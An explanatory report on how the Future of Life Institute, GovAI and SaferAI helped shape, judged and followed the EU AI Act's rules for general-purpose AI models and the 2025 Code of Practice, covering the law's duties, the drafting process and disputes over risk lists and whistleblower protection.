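# How AI safety groups engaged with the European Commission's rules for frontier AI

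## The EU's rules for the most capable AI models, and three groups that sought to shape them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles concern AI systems with particular uses, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Under the Act, a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider". The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees these providers through its AI Office.

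The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no such chapter. Legislators added it somewhat hastily after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and wrote the duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code) later added the detail. Several AI safety groups, meaning nonprofits concerned chiefly with severe harm from the most capable models, took an early interest in these rules. Three of them, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and SaferAI, have between them helped to write the rules, judged the result and worked on enforcement. How much they could change depended on how much the law had left open.

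### What the Act asks of providers

In its current wording, the European Commission's *Article 53* gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and the evaluation results, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office.

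Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The harm may be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must stem from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the leading models of the day. These are hard to measure directly, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps). A thousand chips each performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days of uninterrupted work to do that many. As a rough guide,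 the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that threshold, and it can generate language, images or video.

Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, as the law firm Steptoe explains. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, as another firm, Taylor Wessing, notes. This flexibility matters because computation is a crude proxy for capability. Better training methods yield more capability from the same number of operations.

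For models with systemic risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text on a website that the Institute runs, lists four further duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes adversarial testing, that is, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
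- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
- It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it with adequate cybersecurity.

The duties depend heavily on the terms "adequate" and "state of the art", which the Act does not define. Article 55 also does not set a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, or require testing by anyone outside the company. A provider could read these duties as requiring a serious safety programme or just some paperwork, and the Code was supposed to settle which reading was correct.

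### The Code's legal status

Codes of practice were a compromise added in the final, closed negotiations. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had proposed them in its own version of the chapter. They were apparently prompted by a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding "un-tested norms" for these models and asked for a form of self-regulation.

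Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of such codes. It appointed thirteen independent experts, who wrote the first one over several rounds of consultation. The article also allowed the Commission to write binding common rules instead if the Code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. This gave providers who disliked the drafts a reason to keep taking part.

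The finished Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider. The Safety and Security chapter, which the safety groups focused on, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The same page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

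Signing is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a provider signs, to Meta as much as to OpenAI. A provider that stays outside the Code has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidance for prospective signatories, non-signatories must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about their measures. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code.

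If a company that rejected the Code is still expected to carry out a gap analysis against it, the Code serves as a benchmark for the whole industry, and its wording matters more than the word "voluntary" suggests.

Adherence to the Code is evidence of compliance with the AI Act, possibly strong evidence, but it does not give a signatory a presumption of conformity. In EU product law, that presumption means a company that follows a recognised technical standard counts as complying with the law until an authority shows otherwise. The AI Act grants it only for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and only so far as the standard covers the duty in question. When the Code came out, the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models. It could therefore still find that a signatory that followed the Code faithfully had broken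 the Act.

Signing the Code earns no legal presumption of compliance, but legal commentary has been unreliable on this point. DLA Piper (2025) had it right, while another law firm wrote on Mondaq that adherence should bring "a presumption of compliance" with the obligations that the Code covers. EU legislators should have ended any remaining doubt in July 2026, when they wrote in the preamble to an amending law that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

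### Dates, fines and the amendments of 2026

The duties took effect in stages. Since 2 August 2025, any provider placing a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to comply with them. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce them, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and to help them towards full compliance. Its enforcement powers, which include demanding information, testing models and imposing fines, began on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) marked the date by calling Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

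Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, withholds information or refuses access to a model. When setting the amount, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code, which is another modest benefit of signing.

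*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement began. It is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It postponed nothing for general-purpose models, and the compute threshold, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the three August dates and the maximum fine are the same as in 2024.

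The amendment did change Article 56. The earlier wording, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Nobody had established exactly what that would mean, but on one reading it would have made the Code the only acceptable way to comply, for signatories and non-signatories alike. The amendment removed this power, on the reasoning that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. It also changed the AI Board's role from joint assessor of codes to adviser, whose opinion the Commission must weigh heavily.

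Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, though no procedure for approval remains. The preamble addresses this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2), surely a mistake for Article 55(2).) The Code therefore remains useful in practice, but the Commission has lost its most direct means of making it binding on companies that refuse to sign.

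Another amendment, which affects many of the same companies, gives the AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. The Office gained new powers to inspect these systems and to impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These payments are separate from the Article 101 fines, which apply to models.

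### The three groups

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. It campaigns, funds research and lobbies governments on the dangers of powerful technologies, especially AI. It is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Private donors fund the Institute. By far the largest gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth roughly $665 million. The Institute has policy staff in Brussels and is listed in the EU's transparency register, the public list of organisations that seek to influence EU institutions.

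It also runs the AI Act website and the EU AI Act Newsletter, through which many people outside Brussels follow the law. The site has the Act's text article by article with definitions, a timeline and plain-language guides. This makes an organisation that lobbies for strict rules one of the main sources on what the rules are. The institute keeps the two roles fairly separate on the site. The pages on the Digital Omnibus reproduce the official text, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the Code measure by measure without arguing for more. However, the overview calls the safety report that a provider sends to the AI Office before release "mandatory", although the Code is voluntary and the report is mandatory only for companies that have signed it.

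GovAI is a research centre that began in 2018 as part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, became an independent nonprofit in 2021 and is now based in London. Its staff publish on how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and many of its fellows have gone on to work in government, think tanks and AI companies. It relies on philanthropic grants, and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) has been a major funder. GovAI has influenced policy in Brussels more through research and individual experts than through campaigning. Markus Anderljung, a senior staff member, was one of the independent experts who drafted the Code.

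SaferAI is the youngest of the three, much smaller than the Institute, and the only one based in the EU. Siméon Campos founded it in Paris in 2023. It specialises in AI risk management, adapting methods that industries such as nuclear power and aviation use to estimate and limit the chance of accidents. It has published ratings of how well the leading AI companies manage risk. It too is a nonprofit that depends largely on philanthropic money. Besides responding to the Commission's consultations, SaferAI has taken part in the European standards committee that is writing harmonised standards for high-risk systems under the Act. That experience would matter if the Commission ever requested a standard for general-purpose models, because such a standard would replace the Code as the way to demonstrate compliance and would carry the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks.

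## How the groups took part in writing the rules

### Lobbying on the Act, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their purpose, which left a model with no particular purpose largely outside the rules. The Future of Life Institute objected in its response to the Commission's consultation, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021. The Institute wanted the law to cover future risks as well as present ones, and gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that often linked Muslims with shootings and bombs.

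Slovenia, which held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2021, put an article on "general purpose AI systems" into the Council's text about a year before the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) offered its own wording in three draft articles. Article 4a would have required providers to meet the Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, meet its other high-risk requirements as far as possible, and assess foreseeable misuse. Article 4b would have required an assessment involving a notified body, an outside organisation that checks products under EU law, before a system went on sale. Article 4c would have made the original developer, usually a large American or Chinese company, the responsible provider. This gave the proposal a commercial argument as well as a safety one, because a small European firm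 building on the system would not carry the whole burden of compliance.

At this stage, safety and rights groups made their case together. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of the Institute complained that the Council's new article still failed to address the harms from these systems.

By July 2023 Parliament and Council each had a position on general-purpose AI, and the Institute wrote *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) for the final negotiations between them. Brakel and Uuk repeated the demand for outside assessment, arguing that companies could not be trusted to "self-police". They asked for "know your customer" checks, in which a provider would find out what its business customers were doing with the model, and for a new EU agency to coordinate enforcement. They also wanted the duties written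 into the Act itself, because leaving them to later Commission acts would cause delay.

The Institute had rejected self-regulation four months before France, Germany and Italy proposed it in their November paper. Google (2023) had also favoured it, suggesting in October that "voluntary codes or similar fora" should settle how to assess risks, which models to cover and what safeguards to require. It also opposed using computation as the threshold. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on these models, described the deadlock as of 1 December: Parliament insisted on requirements, the Commission and the Spanish presidency of the Council favoured two tiers of rules, and the three governments held out for "mandatory self-regulation".

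In the settlement, the Institute got binding duties in the Act, with the main responsibility on the original developer. It did not get outside assessment or customer checks, and the AI Office became part of the Commission instead of a separate agency. Google did not get what it wanted on computation, but the Act left the detail to codes of practice, as it wanted.

It is hard to establish how much of this the Institute caused. Its 2022 paper mentions that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), had suggested "a version of this recommendation" in a draft committee opinion, so it is unclear who influenced whom. Other groups were arguing for similar measures. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation concerned mainly with present harms, published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI that more than 50 others signed. RCG, another group working on risks from advanced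 AI, asked for thresholds based on computation. Stanford CRFM had its own two-tier proposal, and *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) noted how closely the Act resembled that proposal, although the proposal's upper tier depended on market impact instead of computation.

Brussels seems to have been one of several audiences for GovAI's research in 2023, and not the main one. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), it shared a survey of experts on safety practices with EU and UK policymakers, and a reference to its report on the risks of open-sourcing powerful models reached the AI Act's negotiators. But the annual report's pages on policy engagement describe work only with the British and American governments.

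### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited organisations to help draw up the Code and opened a consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, held online at the end of September. The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks.

| Stage | Date | Form | Written responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 30 July to 18 September 2024 | Questionnaire in three parts | 427 |
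| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents | Survey open until 30 March |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters | None invited |

Participants joined one or more of four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the duties of providers whose models pose systemic risk: risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and internal governance. The thirteen independent experts chaired or vice-chaired these groups without pay and wrote the text.

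The chairs had an unusual amount of power for outside experts. The committees that write European standards have to reach consensus, but the chairs could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. Their freedom was still limited, because the AI Office gave them legal advice throughout, and the code would have been of little use if the Commission had rejected it or no major company had signed it.

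Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Anka Reuel were vice-chairs of the group on internal governance, which was chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former MEP. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, names all three and gives expertise, experience and independence, including the absence of financial interests, as the AI Office's grounds for choosing them. Anderljung therefore served as an individual and not as GovAI's representative, though GovAI also had some connection to other drafters. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) highlights a paper by Reuel and colleagues, and another that Anderljung wrote with Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of the group on technical measures.

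In the same report, GovAI's director writes that the Code drew on the "outputs and expertise" of GovAI's researchers. GovAI did publish work on the same subjects in 2024, covering risk thresholds, how to grade companies' safety frameworks, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. The Code's third draft required a Framework with risk acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and a Model Report justifying each decision to release. But several AI companies had adopted such frameworks by then, and the chairs cited them as a model, so the resemblance does not show that GovAI was the source.

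SaferAI took part from outside the drafting team. Its staff gave feedback on the drafts, and Malcolm Murray worked on risk governance, the part of the Code closest to SaferAI's specialism.

Of the groups, the Future of Life Institute left the least public evidence of taking part. *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, its page listing its main papers on the law, has nothing on any of the Code's three drafts. The latest entry, from November 2024, is feedback on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. This is weak evidence that the Institute stayed away, because participants sent their comments through a survey and did not have to publish them. Still, its public record on the Code's wording is thin compared with the draft articles it published in 2022 and the detailed amendments it published in 2023.

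### Who could talk to the drafters

Providers of general-purpose models met the chairs in dedicated workshops during each round. Other participants could send written comments, but they met the chairs live mainly in four plenaries, where few of them got to speak.

Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, has defended this arrangement. He argues that Article 56 invites providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". He also argues that only providers are bound by the duties and can sign the code, and that they know best how the technology works and what its limits are. He adds that the chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked.

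Peukert's reading of Article 56 is sound, and a code written without the companies would probably have contained some unworkable rules. His point about expertise is weaker, because the companies that best understand the models also know which tests would embarrass them. The chairs therefore needed people who could tell a technical objection from a commercial one. Offering meetings on request also favours organisations with a full-time Brussels office over those with a single policy officer. Peukert helped to run the process he is defending, although he worked on copyright rather than safety.

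The complaints continued to the end. In July 2025, a group of MEPs asked the Commission why most providers had reportedly received the full final draft when the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant changes, Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) lists which meetings should be open as one of the questions other regulators could learn from.

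Industry also complained about the process. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and accuses the drafters of reviving ideas that legislators had rejected. It objects to mandatory third-party risk assessments, extensive public reporting and numerical performance indicators. "Civil society" is a loose description of thirteen people who were mostly academics, but the complaint has some basis. Although companies had better access to the drafters, some of the drafters came from AI safety research. The three groups' positions were very uneven, since only GovAI had a colleague on the drafting team.

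### Which risks a provider must always assess

The alliance between safety and rights groups came under strain when the drafters had to list risks. The first draft put offensive cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the top, and "large-scale illegal discrimination" last. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, called this backwards. It argued that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms that researchers had already documented, such as biased models and leaks of personal data. It said companies would focus on whatever the Code named, so speculative entries would take resources away from real ones. CDT Europe wanted a broader entry on discrimination and new entries for privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It also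 wanted the risks ordered from least to most speculative.

The paper assessed the models of late 2024, and its argument depended on how the drafters should weigh the probability of a harm against its severity. A provider that waited for documented harm from a biological weapon would act too late. But CDT Europe was right that the list would influence spending, which explains why both camps fought over it.

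The third draft went further in the direction CDT Europe had criticised. It kept four risks that every signatory had to assess: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It moved risks to fundamental rights to a separate list "for potential consideration".

This angered the people who had negotiated the law. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the responsible Commission vice-president that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention". Brando Benifei had led Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas had negotiated for the Council. The eight signatories ranged from the centre-right to the Greens. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks providers must assess. High-impact capabilities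 help determine whether a model is covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk, including those to rights and democracy.

Sixteen organisations and individuals followed with *Civil society’s urgent warning*, which sets out the reasons offered for the change and replies to each:

- Many companies already used safety frameworks built around severe risks, so adopting that approach would make compliance easy. The signatories replied that almost none of those frameworks dealt meaningfully with human rights.
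- Harm to rights arises more clearly in finished products, whose makers have duties of their own. The signatories answered that it also comes from how a developer trains a model, and that the Act requires assessment over the model's whole life.
- Systemic risks must, by definition, arise from high-impact capabilities. The signatories called this a misreading and cited the negotiators' letter.

The drafters' strongest argument was based on the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) describes it as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, and bias, for instance, does not seem specific to those capabilities because it is common in weak models as well as strong ones. The negotiators quoted only the later words of the definition, which list the interests at stake. Yet those words include fundamental rights, so the drafters could hardly treat all risks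 to those rights as optional. The argument from existing company practice was the weakest of the three, because the Act was meant to set a standard for that practice.

None of the three safety groups signed the civil society letter, but two other organisations that work on the safety of advanced AI, The Future Society and Pour Demain, did.

In the final text, the four risks remain mandatory for every signatory. Risks to rights are now among the types that a signatory must consider when it looks for further systemic risks, though it may conclude that none qualifies. According to Andrews, Benifei counted the provisions on fundamental rights among the things he and his colleagues had secured.

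### The summer of 2025

On 25 June 2025, when the final text of the Code of Practice was already overdue, more than 40 signatories wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes their claim that large providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, they asked for mandatory third-party testing of models with systemic risk, a way to update the Code quickly in an emergency, and more staff for the AI Office, with 100 people in its safety unit and 200 in the Office as a whole.

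There is little public evidence that the letter was the work of the safety groups, though it is sometimes attributed to them. CAIDP, CADE and ALLAI's *Open Letter* all publicised it without naming an organiser. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, reported that its president had signed. None of the three accounts mentions the Future of Life Institute, GovAI or SaferAI, though each names only a few of the signatories. The only connection is that the letter's requests are close to what the Institute had sought since 2022.

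About a week later, the heads of 46 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, pushed in the other direction, asking the Commission for a two-year pause before the Act's main obligations took effect. The Commission refused, but a year later the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which was part of what the companies wanted.

When the final Code came out on 10 July, Benifei, Voss and three other MEPs alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute and provisions on assessing and reducing risk to be weakened. Safety advocates also objected to the loss of whistleblower protection. A comparison of the third draft with the final text supports some of these criticisms.

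Whistleblowers lost the most between the third draft and the final chapter. In Commitment II.13 of the draft, signatories promised not to retaliate against any worker who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind workers every year of any AI Office mailbox for such reports. This commitment was dropped when the number of commitments fell from sixteen to ten. The final chapter mentions non-retaliation only as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture", so it is now a sign of good practice rather than a firm promise. Workers still have some protection because Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements, but the directive may do little for staff in California.

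The change on public transparency is smaller. The third draft covered it in a separate commitment, II.16, which already limited publication to cases where it was "necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The final text keeps a similar condition, calls for summaries of the Framework and Model Reports, and places the measure under a broader commitment on documentation. The published drafts do not show whether the removals were last-minute, because the Commission did not publish the versions written between March and July.

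Industry was also dissatisfied, and Andrews reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association still called the Code too prescriptive. Most of the large American developers signed it anyway, with Meta the main exception, as did smaller European companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha. The Commission and the AI Board had published their favourable assessments by 1 August, three weeks after the text appeared. This speed suggests that the main companies and the Commission had settled their essential demands before publication.

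### What can be traced to a particular group

Outside testing is the best-documented demand. The Institute asked for it in 2022 and 2023, but legislators left it out of the Act. The first draft of the Code then called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted by The Decoder. By the third draft, a provider could skip the outside assessment if its model counted as sufficiently safe, and the final text also has exceptions. Something like the Institute's proposal now exists in a voluntary form, but Stanford CRFM and the signatories of the June letter also wanted outside scrutiny, and no published document links the drafters' decision to the Institute's papers.

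Anderljung is the clearest example of direct participation. He was one of three people who led the work on internal governance, and his name is on the finished chapter. There is no public record of which sentences he wrote, argued for, or tried and failed to keep. SaferAI's contribution is even harder to identify because the chairs combined its comments with hundreds of others.

The second draft of the Code contained numerical performance indicators and the third dropped them, but the text alone does not show why. The industry paper in the German register had attacked the indicators as a distraction from real safety work. GovAI researchers, including Anderljung, had published a case for regulating frontier AI through broad principles at first and making the rules more specific later. Either argument could explain the deletion, as could the chairs' stated wish to simplify the Code. The chairs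 know which consideration mattered most, but until 10 July 2030 their confidentiality declarations bar them from disclosing details of the drafting without the AI Office's written approval.

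## How the groups judged the finished Code

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both commented on the Code within weeks of its publication. GovAI appears to have published no assessment of its own. Markus Anderljung signed the drafters' statement as a vice-chair, not on behalf of GovAI. The statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls the Code's safety and security chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world".

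### The risk cycle

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least once before it puts a model on the EU market. The assessment has four steps:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, tracing the path from model to harm, and estimating the probability and severity of that harm.
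3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its Framework.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

The first step must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

SaferAI's founder gave a hypothetical example of the second step in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). A company might estimate that, with certain safeguards, there is a 1 to 10% chance that someone will misuse its model to kill more than a thousand people. Suppose the risk is a biological weapon. The company writes a scenario in which someone with little laboratory training uses the model to produce a pathogen. It then tests how much the model would help such a person and arrives at Campos's range.

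Next, the company compares the result with its risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities but may also include risk estimates. If the company had set its limit at 5%, part of the estimated range would exceed it, and the safety margin the Code requires would also count against release. The company might then restrict the model to vetted users and estimate again. If the new range were 0.1 to 1%, it could go ahead. A competitor with a limit of 20% could have released the first version and still followed the cycle correctly.

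### What SaferAI expected to change

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI responded two days after the Code's publication, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He thought risk modelling and risk estimates were a major advance. Until then, companies had mostly compared test results with capability thresholds, which shows what a model can do but not how likely it is to cause harm. He also pointed out that no company's framework fully covered the four mandatory risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's omitted loss of control.

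Papadatos also welcomed the duty to use external evaluators. A signatory can avoid it if the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the signatory must count the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model.

His colleague Malcolm Murray praised the governance duties. A signatory must specify who oversees, manages, monitors and checks its handling of systemic risk. It is sure to meet this duty if a board committee oversees this work, an executive who does not also run research or products monitors it, and an internal audit function checks it. A signatory may choose another arrangement but must then show that it is adequate. Campos, who said this part of the chapter had surprised him most, mistakenly described the first arrangement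 as mandatory.

Campos expected the Code to improve the best companies more than the worst. Companies had been "cherry picking" practices, so none was ahead on everything, and a common list would push the leaders to fill their gaps. He expected the worst companies to do the minimum and doubted that the EU alone could stop them. His "rough guess" was that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments by mid-2026. He was less sure about security, because the chapter requires protection against insiders as well as outside hackers. Anthropic had removed insiders from the threats covered by its own comparable standard ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Campos called the late removal of whistleblower protection one of the Code's biggest failures.

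All three had some stake in the text. Papadatos disclosed that he had given feedback on the drafts, and Murray had worked on risk governance during the drafting. Campos said SaferAI was working on risk modelling and risk estimation, two of the fields he expected the Code to advance. Papadatos overstated the incentive to sign, since he thought signing brought a presumption of conformity. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, made the same mistake but agreed with SaferAI on the substance, writing that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

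### Whether the rules went beyond existing practice

Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of EU policy, seemed to say the opposite in an article with Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act as an adviser to Brando Benifei. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) concluded that "the rules reflect what many companies already do". They noted that many of the companies concerned had made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit and published frameworks, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched best practice.

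Caroli and Uuk were arguing against delaying the rules, so it suited them to present the rules as easy to meet. Their article appeared hours before the final text, although participants had seen an overview a week earlier. They did not think the Code was strong, and said the drafters had already "substantially weakened" it. They also said the Institute was one of the participating stakeholders.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published the next day by Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), helps to test the claim. For each measure in the third draft, they looked for relevant passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and model cards. They found passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures.

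This gives Uuk limited support. Five companies are a minority of those in the study, and a relevant passage may fall well short of what the measure requires. The study compared documents, not conduct, and includes a caveat that it does not indicate legal compliance. It also used the Code's third draft rather than the final text. Campos was one of the study's eight authors, so he knew of these precedents when he predicted large changes.

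SaferAI's later rating of twelve companies' frameworks shows how both sides could be right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion.

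| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Good practice existed, as Uuk said, but it was scattered across companies, and none came close to combining it all. The governance figures support Murray's emphasis. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, even though other companies' documents described good arrangements. Papadatos's claim that the Code was new holds up best in risk analysis, where no company had much worth copying. The percentages measure written commitments against criteria that build on SaferAI's own model of risk management, so they are not rates of compliance with the Code.

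The Institute's own work soon cast some doubt on Uuk's claim. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the Code's rule on external evaluators with the practice of eight companies. A month later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts grade the companies, reported that safety practices were "below the bar set by emerging standards", including the Code. The reviewers found that companies lacked independent oversight and measurable thresholds, among other basics. Uuk's claim is easier to defend if it refers to what companies had promised rather than what they did.

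### Criticisms of the chapter

SaferAI's most basic criticism was that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Papadatos contrasted this with American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. The Code sets no such limit, and it lets companies express risk estimates in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

Papadatos conceded that regulators could not yet set sound limits for every risk, because the methods are too immature. CSET added that a company must at least define its criteria in advance, so it cannot adjust them to suit a release. This is only partly right, because a signatory can still move its limit by revising its Framework, provided that it records what it changed and why, and sends the new version to the AI Office within five working days.

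Another check on providers' discretion is the requirement to use "state of the art" methods for tasks such as testing and risk modelling. This requirement does little if the companies decide what the phrase means. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) summarises a memo on this problem by Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), including Papadatos and Uuk. They want the wider community of experts to establish the state of the art, and the AI Office to assess new methods and keep a register. This would limit how companies measure risk, but they would still choose how much risk to accept.

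Papadatos also doubted that fines of up to 3% of turnover would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Campos was more hopeful. Company representatives had told him they gave the Code much higher priority than any voluntary commitment, and he thought they cared about selling in the EU. Private conversations are weak evidence, though most of the large American developers did sign the Code. Campos expected the AI Office to escalate slowly, and could imagine a fine for Meta within twelve to eighteen months, a period ending in February 2027.

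Staff at SaferAI disagreed about the lighter treatment of "similarly safe or safer" models, which need no external evaluation and no published summary of their Model Reports. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a safe reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must raise no materially different risk scenario. Murray saw a possible loophole, but Campos thought the exemptions were sensibly targeted. Campos argued that if a company releases large, medium and small versions of a model together and has shown that the largest is safe, it should not have to repeat most of the work for the others.

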